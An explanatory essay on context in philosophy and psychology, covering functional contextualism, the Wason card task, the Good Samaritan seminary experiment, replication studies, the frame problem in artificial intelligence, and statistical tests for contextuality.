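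The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Root Metaphor* uses the example of brushing your teeth. We ordinarily experience this as one event whose features define one another, though we could divide it into a brush, some paste and a series of arm movements. Its context includes its history, so a full account might mention what the dentist said last spring. This is a much broader use of context than in the committee example, where one fact about the surroundings helped to make the act a vote. Contextualists hold that no event is separable from its context. Yet a woman who brushes her teeth in the garden is still brushing her teeth, so at least some of the context seems to make no difference to what she is doing.

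Pepper's book reached psychology partly through Hayes, Hayes and Reese (1988), whose review *Finding the philosophical core* connects it with behaviour analysis, B. F. Skinner's tradition of explaining behaviour by the conditions around it and its past consequences. They trace the quarrels between behaviour analysts and other psychologists to disagreements about human nature and the purposes of science. Steven Hayes called his own version functional contextualism. It aims to predict and influence behaviour through general rules, whereas a historian, for example, may want only to understand one event in detail. It is the philosophy behind acceptance and commitment therapy. If a man stays at home because he thinks "I'll panic if I go out", a therapist of this school is less interested in whether the thought is accurate than in the circumstances in which it keeps him indoors and how to change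 them.

The most radical part of contextualism is its theory of truth. According to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Truth Criterion*, an analysis is true if it includes enough of the context to achieve its goal. Contextualists call this "successful working" and deny that truth depends on how well an idea matches reality.

The obvious objection is that success requires a goal, and the theory cannot show that one goal is better than another. If successful working is the only test, we can test a goal only by asking whether it serves a further goal. Functional contextualists largely accept this. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Varieties of Contextualism* sets out their reply that analysts must state their goals, because the context of any act is endless and without a goal nobody would know which part of it to study or when to stop.

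This is good advice, and it makes analyses easier to compare. A therapist who wants the man to leave the house and a novelist who wants to convey what his days are like needn't argue about whose account is true. But as with "green", we can name one factor, the purpose, without having a rule for working out which features of the context serve it.

Declaring a goal also doesn't solve the problems with defining truth as successful working. People once blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, and draining the marshes did reduce it. The bad-air theory worked for the goal of reducing malaria, so on this account it was true. A functional contextualist can answer that the theory fails for other goals, such as deciding whether to sleep under a net. But it fails because mosquitoes carry malaria, and they carried it whatever anyone's goal was. Whether an analysis has worked is also a question of fact,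 such as whether the man now leaves the house. If "he leaves the house" is true only in so far as saying so serves a goal, we have to ask whether it is true that saying so serves that goal, and the same question arises again without end. If it is simply true, successful working isn't the only kind of truth.

A psychologist can use the act in context as a unit of study without accepting this theory of truth. How useful the unit is depends on how much situations affect behaviour, and there is a good deal of evidence about that.

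### Four cards

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true? The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule. Many people choose the 4, but it can't refute the rule, which allows a consonant behind an even number. Usually only about one person in ten solves the puzzle.

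In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox, of the University of Florida, asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. Each card showed a person's drink on one side and age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. The officer has to check the beer drinker and the underage person, which corresponds to choosing A and 7. According to Nautilus, 75 per cent of people chose correctly.

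Realistic content doesn't always help. In earlier experiments, people did better with rules about travel, and British participants did better with a rule that sealed letters need a more expensive stamp. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Griggs and Cox found no such improvement among American participants with either rule. They concluded that a realistic story helps only when it reminds people of the answer, as a story about underage drinking would for most students.

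But memory can't be the whole explanation. The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade asked people to imagine that they managed a department store and had to check that a manager had approved every receipt for more than $30. Nearly 70 per cent chose the right cards. Few of them can have checked receipts for a living, so they more plausibly relied on knowing how permission works in general, although InThinking, a teaching site, counts the result as support for the memory account. Psychology in Action similarly concludes that people rely on knowledge more abstract than particular memories and more concrete than logic. Psychologists have disagreed about what this knowledge is. Some posit an evolved ability to detect cheats, and others think that people solve the puzzle with the skills they use to understand stories and conversation.

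The two puzzles also involve different tasks. The person with the letters and numbers has to find out whether a rule is true. The police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who are breaking it, and it remains the law however many people break it. So the experiments are poor evidence that the same task gets different answers in different contexts, because the story changes the task. They do count against the idea that people apply a single skill of logical reasoning to every problem.

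### The seminarians in the alley

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) tested whether people's situation or their kind of religious belief better predicts whether they will help a stranger. They took the idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man and a despised foreigner stops to help. First, 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religion. Forty-seven returned for the experiment, and Darley and Batson excluded seven of them, mostly because those students had become suspicious.

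Each student had a few minutes to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on the jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent him to another building to record it, and told him that he was late, that he should go straight over, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way he passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was part of the experiment, and rated each student from 0 (did not notice that the man might need help) to 5 (refused to leave the man, or insisted on taking him somewhere). Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help. The group sizes in the table follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

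| Condition | Students | Offered help | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) | 3.00 |
| Go straight over | 22 | 10 (45%) | 1.82 |
| Already late | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.70 |
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 19 | 10 (53%) | 2.26 |
| Talk on jobs | 21 | 6 (29%) | 1.33 |

In one experiment, being in a hurry had a statistically significant effect on whether students going to give a talk stopped to help a man, but the topic of the talk did not. None of the measures of religious belief predicted who would stop. Darley and Batson report that several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

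Only ten students were in the late group, and nine of them walked on, so the true effect of hurry could be a good deal smaller. The result for the talk is weaker still. Darley and Batson write that thinking about the parable "did not increase helping behavior", but the online essay *Good Samaritans in experiments* rightly objects that their data don't establish this. The share of students who stopped was nearly twice as large among those given the parable. With groups of 19 and 21, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points fewer helpers to about 54 points more, so the parable may have made no difference or a very large one.

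The students' characters were still related to how they behaved. Among the 16 who helped, the more orthodox were more likely to press help on the man after he said he would be all right (a correlation of 0.63). Darley and Batson noticed this only afterwards, and 16 people is a very small sample, but the finding fits their suggestion that the situation controls the immediate decision to stop, while character can have more influence on what the person does next.

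Their interviews make it hard to say what the late students' situation was. Almost all of them remembered the man and agreed he might have needed help, but some had not realised this while they were in the alley. Others seemed upset afterwards, and had apparently decided to keep going because the experimenter was relying on them. So hurry may have changed how some students understood what they saw, and for others it may have made walking past a way of keeping an appointment.

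### How much the setting matters

Experiments like these show that some situations affect behaviour in some places. If these effects were very sensitive to context, researchers who repeated an experiment elsewhere would often get a different result, and many do. The Reproducibility Project repeated 100 published psychology studies, nearly all of which had reported a significant result, and found a significant result in just over a third.

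In 2016 Jay Van Bavel and three colleagues proposed that context partly explains why some psychology results fail to replicate. Three students rated how likely each of 100 results was to change with the time, culture, location or population, without knowing which had replicated. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything* quotes Van Bavel's example of a study of whether African Americans find an advertisement for a "color-blind work environment" reassuring or threatening. The result would presumably differ between Birmingham, Alabama, in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s. A study of how people perceive the shapes and colours of abstract objects should depend much less on place and time. Results rated as more sensitive to context replicated less often, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation.

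In *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, the psychologist Yoel Inbar pointed out that the project's studies came from two fields. Of the 43 in cognitive psychology, 53 per cent replicated, against 28 per cent of the 57 in social and personality psychology, and the students had rated the cognitive studies as much less sensitive to context. Within each field, the relationship between context sensitivity and replication almost vanished (r = −0.04 and −0.08). Van Bavel and his colleagues had reported that the relationship did not differ between the fields, but that does not show that a relationship remains once field is taken into account. Inbar compares the mistake to linking beards with height, when men are both taller and more often bearded than women.

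*The replication crisis, context sensitivity, and the Simpson's (Paradox)* (Psych Brief, 2016) reports Van Bavel's reply that one can't remove the influence of the field, because the field is part of what the ratings measure. The reply has some merit, since sensitivity to context may be why social psychology replicates less well, as Inbar allows. But the two fields differ in many other ways, and the ratings varied a good deal within each, so they should have predicted replication there too. However, 57 studies are too few to rule out a correlation as strong as −0.23 within social psychology, so the question remains open.

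*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and a large team of collaborators, 2018) tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, giving each experiment to about half of the samples. The replications produced a significant effect in the original direction for 15 of the 28 findings. The median effect size was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

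If context were the main reason for the failed replications, effects that were close to zero on average should have appeared in some samples and not in others, but only one of them varied significantly between samples. Most of the variation was among the largest effects, and even there it was modest. Klein and his collaborators measured it by τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effect across samples, and only one of the 28 effects had a τ above 0.20. For example, with an average effect of 0.60 and a τ of 0.10, about 95 per cent of samples would have a true effect between 0.40 and 0.80. The order of the tasks made very little difference, as did whether people took part in a laboratory or online. Results were much the same in Western, educated, rich societies as in others.

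*Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) objects that the project compared arbitrary features of context, whereas an effect may depend on the particular features that matter according to the theory behind it. Bryan had found that people were more likely to vote after a survey that asked about "being a voter" than after one that asked about "voting", supposedly because they want to be the kind of person who votes. He ran his experiments just before the 2008 presidential election and a hard-fought election for governor. Critics repeated them with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect, but they did so before primary elections in August 2014, when few people can have taken much pride in being a voter because nearly half of the races had only one candidate. The critics later tried again before more prominent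 elections, and Bryan and his co-authors argue from a reanalysis of those data that the effect does appear. They admit that they aren't impartial, and the journal has since published a correction to the article.

Even so, they are right that Many Labs 2 couldn't have detected dependence of this kind. Every site used the same materials, so the project varied people's locations but revealed little about differences in purpose, which mattered in the example of Pia's leaves. People who blame context for a failed replication should name the relevant feature before the next attempt. Psych Brief cites the critic Daniel Berger's complaint that without such predictions, "context sensitivity" can excuse any result.

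### Dispositions with situations as inputs

The simplest account is that people have stable dispositions and situations supply the inputs. Let *d* be an agent's dispositions, *s* the situation and *b* what the agent does, so that *b* = *f*(*d*, *s*). The effect of either *d* or *s* may depend on the other. The account requires that we can describe *d* and *s* separately, and that *d* stays much the same when *s* changes.

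Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so their experiment can't count against general character traits, though it is often taken to. Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help. Perhaps five of them would always do so and three never would, or perhaps each of the eight would do so about five times in eight. Telling these apart would require observing the same students repeatedly. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did something like this with honesty in the 1920s, and according to Darley and Batson, a person who was honest in one situation was not especially likely to be honest in the next. This is evidence against a general trait of honesty. People could still have narrower dispositions, such as never copying in examinations, but if we need a new disposition for every situation, we are only listing what people did.

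Some psychologists think that behaviour and context are harder to separate. *Replication and the Establishment of Scientific Truth* (2020) observes that spectators who go to the same stadium on two Saturdays never meet the same social situation twice, and infers that psychological truth is relative to context. This inference has the same weakness as Casasanto and Lupyan's argument about concepts. Two situations can differ in many ways that don't affect what people do, and Many Labs 2 suggests that this is common.

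The late students who didn't see a man in need are a better reason for doubt, since the situation they responded to depended partly on them. A defender of stable dispositions can describe the alley in neutral terms, as a man groaning in a doorway, and count the tendency to overlook him when late as one of the student's dispositions. This keeps *d* and *s* separate, but *d* then includes much of what we wanted to explain. Situations can also change dispositions. A student who learned afterwards what he had walked past might stop for strangers for the rest of his life. The account can allow for this by letting *d* change slowly, as any theory of learning does, and would have a problem only if *d* changed with every new situation.

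On the present evidence, stable dispositions that take situations as inputs explain what people do better than situations alone, provided that the dispositions are fairly narrow and include ways of seeing a situation. Many Labs 2 ran the same experiments in many places, and most of the effects it tested were effects of situations, because the experimenters gave people different stories or questions and compared their answers. Where there was an effect, people in very different places usually responded to the difference in much the same way, as we should expect if they have fairly stable dispositions. Whether a raised hand is a vote is a separate question, which no experiment on a committee's members could settle, because the answer depends on the committee's rules.

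The account leaves open which features of a situation belong in *s*. Experimenters choose a few in advance, such as how late a student is, and hold the rest as steady as they can. The students had to pick out for themselves what mattered in the alley, within a few seconds.

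## How a thinker finds what is relevant in a context

The relevance problem is the problem of how a system finds what matters in a situation without checking everything. Many writers call it the frame problem, a name first used for a narrower puzzle in logic. People routinely ignore irrelevant details, such as the number of bricks in an alley's walls, without noticing that they do. Researchers in artificial intelligence found this ability hard to explain when they tried to build machines that had it.

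### Two rules and three robots

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic so that a machine could deduce the effects of its own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates a difficulty with this using two rules: an object has a new colour after someone paints it, and a new position after someone moves it. Suppose a machine paints a red box blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. It can deduce that the box is in the garden, but not that the box is blue, because the rules leave open whether moving a box changes its colour. We have to add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With *M* kinds of action and *N* properties we need almost *M* × *N* of these axioms, so 100 actions and 500 properties would require nearly 50,000.

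A much shorter rule would be that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence to the contrary. But this rule must let new premises cancel old conclusions, which classical logic does not allow. For example, if we learn that the machine put the box down in a pot of green paint, we should stop believing that the box is blue. Logicians have since developed systems that can do this, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

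Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* uses a story about three robots to explain why a larger problem remains. The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. The next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, putting thousands of irrelevant implications on a list of things to ignore.

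Dennett's robot R2D1 fails because it can dismiss an implication as irrelevant only after considering it. Better knowledge wouldn't help. Dennett imagines that another robot, R1D1, knows the probability of every effect, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon and one of 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time. So he denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which concerns what we ought to believe about the future given our evidence. Assuming that nothing changes without evidence of change doesn't help either, since R1 failed by assuming that its action would change only what its plan mentioned.

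Jerry Fodor described the general problem of finding what is relevant as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. He thought anything a person believes might turn out to be relevant to anything else. What matters also depends on the task. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea should notice that it can now fill the cup, but a robot that is cleaning the cupboard should notice the bare shelf. The amount people know is only part of the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to work out that those are the things to look up.

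In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) complains that the name "frame problem" has come to cover only superficially related objections to computer models of the mind. He has a point, because a concise way of writing down what an action leaves unchanged does not help us work out which of our beliefs to use.

Perhaps people don't solve the general problem. They use rules of thumb that limit what they consider, and so they overlook things. The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, replies with a dilemma. If people must judge when to use a rule, they have to know what is relevant to that judgement, and the problem returns. If they apply the rule everywhere, we have no reason to expect it to leave out only what doesn't matter. But there could be such a reason if evolution or experience had selected the rule because it worked. People who follow the rule "look first at whatever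 is moving" ignore a great deal, mostly things that don't matter, without having to judge what is relevant. Such a rule is reliable only while the world stays roughly as it was when the rule proved useful.

### Dreyfus's regress

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the problem came from the way artificial intelligence pictured the mind. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus describes a program that follows rules to interpret a picture:

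1. To pick out two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised a face.
2. To recognise a face, it must pick out the features that matter, such as shape and hair, from the shadows and highlights.
3. It can tell that these features matter only in a broader context, such as a scene in a home, where it can expect faces.
4. To recognise a scene in a home, it must pick out what matters there, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds.
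5. It can tell that the people matter only in a still broader context, and so on without end.

Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, proposed giving programs "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and the facts that normally matter in them. These frames are different from frame axioms. Dreyfus (2007) replies in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that a program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party. He adds that programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided this difficulty by confining their programs to "micro-worlds", where they could decide beforehand which few features might matter. In our terms, these programs worked only where context-dependence was listable.

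The regress assumes that a program must finish recognising the context before it can pick out the features, or the other way round. But it might do both at once, much as people solve crosswords, where a doubtful answer across and a doubtful answer down can confirm each other. Two dots make a face a little more likely, and so does an oval outline, and together they may settle the matter without any broader context. This replaces the regress with a search, because the program must have faces among the possibilities it is trying out. In a micro-world the programmer can supply the possibilities. Elsewhere nobody has listed them, and a program that tried everything it could think of would be in R1D1's position. (Whether neural networks, which learn from examples, escape the regress is a further question.)

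### Why Dreyfus rejected stored rules and facts

Wheeler finds three claims behind the regress. Dreyfus drew them from phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience, and especially from Martin Heidegger. All three count against the usual view in cognitive science that people act intelligently by building, storing and using representations in their heads.

One claim is that context is holistic, meaning that each thing in it gets its significance from its links to other things. In Wheeler's example, he is using his office computer to write a paper, which is part of being an academic. But the computer is also linked to computer games, to negotiations with his son about how long to play them, to being a good parent, and to taking the boy to football matches. A program that had to represent the whole context of writing the paper would never finish. However, these distant links are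 a problem only if they may matter to the task, and Wheeler can presumably finish a paragraph without thinking about football. Dreyfus has a better example of distant facts that matter. People betting on a horse can usually make do with its age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner, and people who know about racing can see that such a fact matters when they come across it.

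Dreyfus also claims that skill is know-how, which can't be reduced to knowledge of facts. It makes people ready for whatever normally turns up in a situation. Searle's Background includes the same sort of know-how. In Wheeler's reconstruction, Dreyfus concludes that representations can't explain skill, because they are a form of factual knowledge. But a representation in the brain needn't be something the person knows. A cyclist's brain might track how far the bicycle is leaning, though the cyclist couldn't tell us the angle. So know-how may depend on representations even if it doesn't reduce to knowledge of facts.

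For Wheeler, the most important claim is that we can't add relevance to elements that start without it. Heidegger remarked that we first hear a creaking wagon or a motorcycle, and that it takes a very artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. Cognitive scientists have usually assumed the reverse. David Marr, for example, thought the main task of vision was to get from patterns of light on the retina to the three-dimensional shapes of objects, and neither the patterns nor the shapes depend on what matters to the viewer. Something else must then mark which shapes matter. If it is another context-neutral representation, a further one has to determine when it applies, and so on.

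What people notice about their own thinking is weak evidence of how their brains work. Dennett compares studying thinking by introspection to trying to work out how a magician saws a lady in half by watching very closely from the audience. The brain may process a sound extensively before a person hears it as a motorcycle. Still, the argument about adding relevance holds up without any appeal to experience. For the levels of rules to end, something has to respond to the situation without first consulting a rule about whether to respond.

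Dreyfus infers that people never have to add relevance to a situation, since they always find themselves in one that already matters to them. Heidegger's word for this is "thrownness". Wheeler agrees, but thinks this account is radically incomplete until someone describes a machine made of ordinary parts that could find itself in such a situation.

### Webb's cricket

Wheeler separates the problem of how a mechanism can act appropriately and flexibly within a context from the problem of how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say how many there might be.

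His main example for the problem within a context is Barbara Webb's robot, which copies how a female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to the sound, so she can reach him if she keeps moving towards that side. Each ear affects her movements through a nerve cell whose activity dies away at a rate that matches the song's rhythm. Sounds with the wrong rhythm don't produce the movements that would take her to their source. Webb comments that "there is no need to process sounds in general".

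This mechanism helps because the cricket never identifies a sound and then decides whether it is relevant. She is built so that only the right song can set off her approach, which leaves no neutral element for a further rule to interpret. Wheeler calls such mechanisms special-purpose adaptive couplings, and suggests that a set of them could solve the problem of finding what is relevant within a context.

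The mechanisms that find what is relevant can include representations. Nicolas Franceschini and his colleagues built a robot, with an eye partly modelled on a fly's, that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. It detects only motion, so it is blind when it isn't moving. During each movement it makes a temporary map of the directions to avoid, and then takes the clear heading closest to the light. The map leaves out the shapes and absolute positions of the obstacles. Wheeler argues that this robot doesn't have to pick out the relevant facts from a neutral store of them, because it represents the obstacles only as places to steer away from.

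Wheeler argues that similar mechanisms could be at work in insects and humans, even though evolution alone presumably sets an insect's context while culture also shapes ours. Many of our mechanisms would be learned, like a driver's habit of braking at a red light. This addresses the mechanisms' different origins, but not the driver's greater flexibility. The cricket responds only to the rhythm and direction of the sound, so she would also go to a loudspeaker playing the right song. A driver at a red light goes on if a police officer waves her through, and she can also allow for a stuck signal or an ambulance behind her. The contextual factors that affect the cricket can be listed, and her nerve cells embody the list, but it may not be possible to list those that affect the driver.

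Cappuccio and Wheeler's *Ground-Level Intelligence* discusses a related objection from Erik Rietveld, who doubts that the two problems can be separated. People with a disorder called utilization behaviour act on whatever is in front of them, so a patient who sees a bed may start making it, even in someone else's house. He may make it competently and still be acting inappropriately, because he isn't responding to the fact that the house is someone else's. Rietveld concludes that acting well within a context already requires sensitivity to what lies beyond it. This seems right about people. Special-purpose mechanisms might explain how the patient makes the bed, but not why other visitors leave it alone.

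### Moving between contexts

Wheeler accepts that special-purpose mechanisms don't explain how anyone adapts to new contexts. To explain this, he turns to what the philosopher Andy Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation. In such a system, what each part does partly determines, and partly depends on, what many other parts are doing, and what each part contributes may change radically over time. So we can't assign each part a lasting job, as we can with the parts of Franceschini's robot.

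Wheeler's example is the GasNet, a type of artificial neural network that Phil Husbands and his colleagues used to control robots. The units send simulated electrical signals along their connections, as in other networks, but this activity can also trigger some units to release a simulated gas, which spreads out and changes how the units it reaches respond to their inputs. The researchers evolved these networks on a computer to do simple tasks, such as finding their way to a target. Many of the successful networks had very few units but behaved in complex ways over time. In some, groups of units oscillated at a rate that depended on how the gas spread. A GasNet can thus reorganise itself without anyone rewiring it, and Wheeler suggests that evolution or learning could tune such a system to adapt to new contexts.

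He admits that the evidence is far from decisive. Simple navigation is much simpler than open-ended adaptation, and a system that can reorganise won't necessarily do so in the right way. Weather systems are also full of feedback between their parts, but they aren't sensitive to relevance. Evolution or learning would have to supply that sensitivity, so we still need to know how either could prepare a system for contexts it has never encountered.

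Wheeler made an earlier version of this proposal in his book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), and Dreyfus objected that any use of representations brings the frame problem back. Even if a representation is suited to one kind of action, the system must still find out which of its many representations is relevant now. Dreyfus thinks all our activity rests on a more basic familiarity with the world, which involves no representations. For example, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom and attends to the marks on the blackboard, but if the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows.

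Dreyfus finds a possible mechanism in Walter Freeman's studies of smell in rabbits. In Freeman's model, the olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that handles smells, develops a set of stable patterns of activity through experience, one for each class of smell that has mattered to the rabbit. After a sniff, the activity settles into one of these patterns. The pattern depends on what the smell has come to mean for the rabbit, such as food. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift slightly. The patterns also collapse and form again with each sniff, so the rabbit doesn't get stuck in one. Dreyfus suggests that something similar lets people move between contexts, because situations that have been relevant in the past stay at the edge of our attention and can draw us in.

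In his 2008 paper, Wheeler agrees that this basic familiarity makes our other activities possible, and counts Freeman's model as a case of continuous reciprocal causation. But he denies that every representation raises the frame problem. Within a context, special-purpose couplings remove the problem whether or not they include representations, as Franceschini's robot shows. Wheeler and Dreyfus still disagree about whether continuous reciprocal causation has to explain only movement between contexts or, as Dreyfus thinks, sensitivity to relevance within a context too.

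Wheeler's reply works for a robot with one task. A robot with many tasks also needs a way to select the right map, but that is the problem of moving between contexts, which he never meant the maps to solve. Dreyfus's own account doesn't solve it either. It explains how a situation that has mattered before can matter again, but not how a bettor who has never heard of a jockey fighting with an owner can see that such a fight is relevant. Dreyfus says that such abilities no longer seem mysterious once we see how learning changes the brain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he doesn't explain how people work out what is relevant in these cases.

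Cappuccio and Wheeler add that people can prepare a new context as well as wait for one to draw them in. Before announcing on the radio that Britain was at war, George VI, who stuttered, repeated tongue twisters. His past and his surroundings both discouraged him from speaking, so he used the routine to put himself in a situation where he could. They think such routines work as representations, because they point to a context that doesn't exist yet. They are right that people can prepare contexts, but the example doesn't require representations, since a warm-up might simply relax the speaker.

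Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars have proposed that many specialist processes in the brain work in parallel, each determining the relevance of its own information, and that their contributions come together in a shared workspace. No central process searches for what is relevant, and nothing has to go through all the information item by item, so the proposal avoids R2D1's difficulty. But if each specialist responds only to a fixed range of cues, the system still in effect relies on a list, though a long one whose items can combine in new ways. It is hard to say in advance whether these combinations would be enough for an open-ended world.

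### Andler on judging the context

All these proposals are attempts to explain how a mechanism could find the right context, and they assume that there is one. The philosopher Daniel Andler (2000) questions this assumption in *The normativity of context*. He argues that the situation and the task do not determine the context, and that the context does not determine the outcome. In the notation *f*(*x*, *c*) = *v*, no further function yields *c*, and even when *c* is given there is no function *f*. On his account, people choose a context, well or badly, by a norm that he calls intelligence and that he thinks we can't reduce to anything else. He rejects the naturalist view, on which the context and the constraints it places on what a person should do are matters of fact, and doing well is a matter of having a mind that functions correctly.

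Andler (2003), in *Context*, compares dealing with context to ethics, where hardly anyone now thinks that principles are enough without a sense of what is appropriate in the particular case. Andler keeps the principles, but holds that how one deals with context is a matter of judgement and not of fact. *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism*, which takes up his account, adds that people bend and break rules when they see fit, and that this isn't a failing. But sometimes it surely is a failing, and a theory of judgement has to explain when.

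Dennett retells a story from McCarthy that tests these views. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries will be eaten. A listener suggests crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream, because nobody said there wasn't one. When we exclude bridges, he suggests a helicopter. He then rejects the official solution because the boat might have a leak. He has broken no stated rule and made no logical error, but he has misunderstood the context, and no list of exclusions would be long enough to correct him.

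This case seems to support Andler, because the man's brain may be working normally and he may only be stubborn. But a naturalist can answer that the bridge is irrelevant because people who set puzzles don't intend solvers to add to them. That is a fact, even though nobody could list everything it excludes, and the man has missed it. So even if no rule settles which context is right, a fact still could. R1 made the same kind of mistake. Since R1's goal was to save its battery, the bomb on the wagon was relevant, whether or not anyone judged it to be.

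The naturalist has a harder time explaining what went wrong in the alley. A late student who kept going for the experimenter's sake could correctly see himself either as someone with an appointment to keep or as someone passing a man in trouble. We can't take his aim as given and ask what served it, because the question was which aim should come first. The naturalist might say that a properly functioning human mind puts the man in the doorway first. But natural selection could as easily have favoured people who don't keep others waiting, and if we decide what counts as proper functioning by asking what the student ought to have done, we rely on the norm we were supposed to explain.

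The alley case is also a problem for Andler's view. The man with the bridge seems to lack intelligence, or at least not to be using it, but a student who walks past someone in need may be very intelligent and just not kind enough. So there may be several norms for choosing a context, some of them moral, rather than the single one Andler names.

None of this prevents a mechanism from making such choices. We judge a calculator's answers as right or wrong, even though it is a mechanism. But a theory of the mechanism would not replace the judgement. If we knew everything about how the student's brain worked, we could explain why he walked on, but we would still have to ask whether he should have stopped.

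## The statistical test for contextuality

In quantum physics, "contextuality" is a property of some sets of measurements, and researchers can calculate whether a given set has it. Since the 1990s psychologists have looked for the same property in people's answers to questions, and computer scientists have recently looked for it in language models. Some of these researchers treat a positive result as evidence that words have no meaning until somebody interprets them. This resembles the idea that people construct concepts afresh each time they use them, but the test measures something much narrower.

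### From particles to questions

Physicists can measure some properties of a particle together, but not others. They therefore run several experiments, each on a different combination of properties, and ask whether one underlying description fits all the results. According to *Contextuality, Locality, and the Interpretation of Bell Violations* (2026), that description would be a single joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, including outcomes that nobody could observe together. If no such distribution exists, the results are contextual, and they can't all be values that the particles had beforehand and would have shown whatever else the physicist measured.

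A psychologist can copy the design with four yes/no questions. Each person answers one pair: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1. Every question appears in two pairs, and the other question in the pair is its context. We score yes as +1 and no as −1, and define the correlation for a pair as the average product of its two answers. It is 1 if everyone gives matching answers, −1 if everyone gives opposite answers, and 0 if half the people match and half don't.

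Suppose everyone arrives with a fixed answer to each of the four questions. As we go round the cycle from question 1 back to question 1, a person's answer must change an even number of times, because it ends where it started. So nobody's answers can match in three pairs and differ in the fourth. This also means that if we reverse the sign of one or three of the four products and then add all four, each person's total is 2 or −2, so the average for a group can't exceed 2.

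This limit is called the CHSH inequality, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who turned a theorem of John Bell's into a practical test in 1969. Certain pairs of particles exceed the limit, and quantum theory allows them to reach 2√2, about 2.83.

The parallel attracted psychologists partly because quantum mathematics had already proved useful in modelling judgements. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, attribute the interest largely to philosophical reasons. One such reason is that if people's answers broke the limit, psychologists could not simply be recording answers that people already had.

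### Subtracting direct influence

The inequality applies only if the frequency of each answer to a question stays the same whichever other question is asked with it. Physicists can ensure this by moving two particles so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time, but psychologists have no such method. In an example from Basieva and colleagues, people might say yes to "Do you like chocolate?" more often when the other question is about fear of pain, which makes chocolate sound comforting, than when it is about visits to the dentist. Such a change in frequency is called a direct influence.

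When there is direct influence, we already know that people aren't giving answers from a fixed list. As Dzhafarov, Kujala and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data*, one variable can't have two distributions, so there is no reason to go on and check the inequality. But we might still ask whether direct influence accounts for all of the dependence on context. Ehtibar Dzhafarov, Janne Kujala and their co-workers developed a theory called Contextuality-by-Default to answer this. For four questions in four overlapping pairs, the criterion works like this:

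1. Reverse the signs of one or three of the four correlations, choosing whichever gives the largest sum. Call this sum *S*.
2. For each question, find how far its average answer differs between its two pairs. Call the total of the four differences Δ.
3. The set of answers is contextual if *S* − Δ is greater than 2.

Suppose the correlations are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and half the people say yes to each question in each pair, so every average is 0. The largest sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, and there is nothing to subtract. Since 4 is greater than 2, the answers are contextual.

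The same correlations can occur without contextuality. Suppose 75 per cent of people say yes to each question in the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, and 50 per cent do in the other two pairs. A question's average is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers, so each question has an average of 0.5 in one pair and 0 in the other. The differences between these averages add up to 2 over the four questions. Subtracting this from the 4 given by the correlations leaves 2, which is not greater than 2, so the answers are not contextual.

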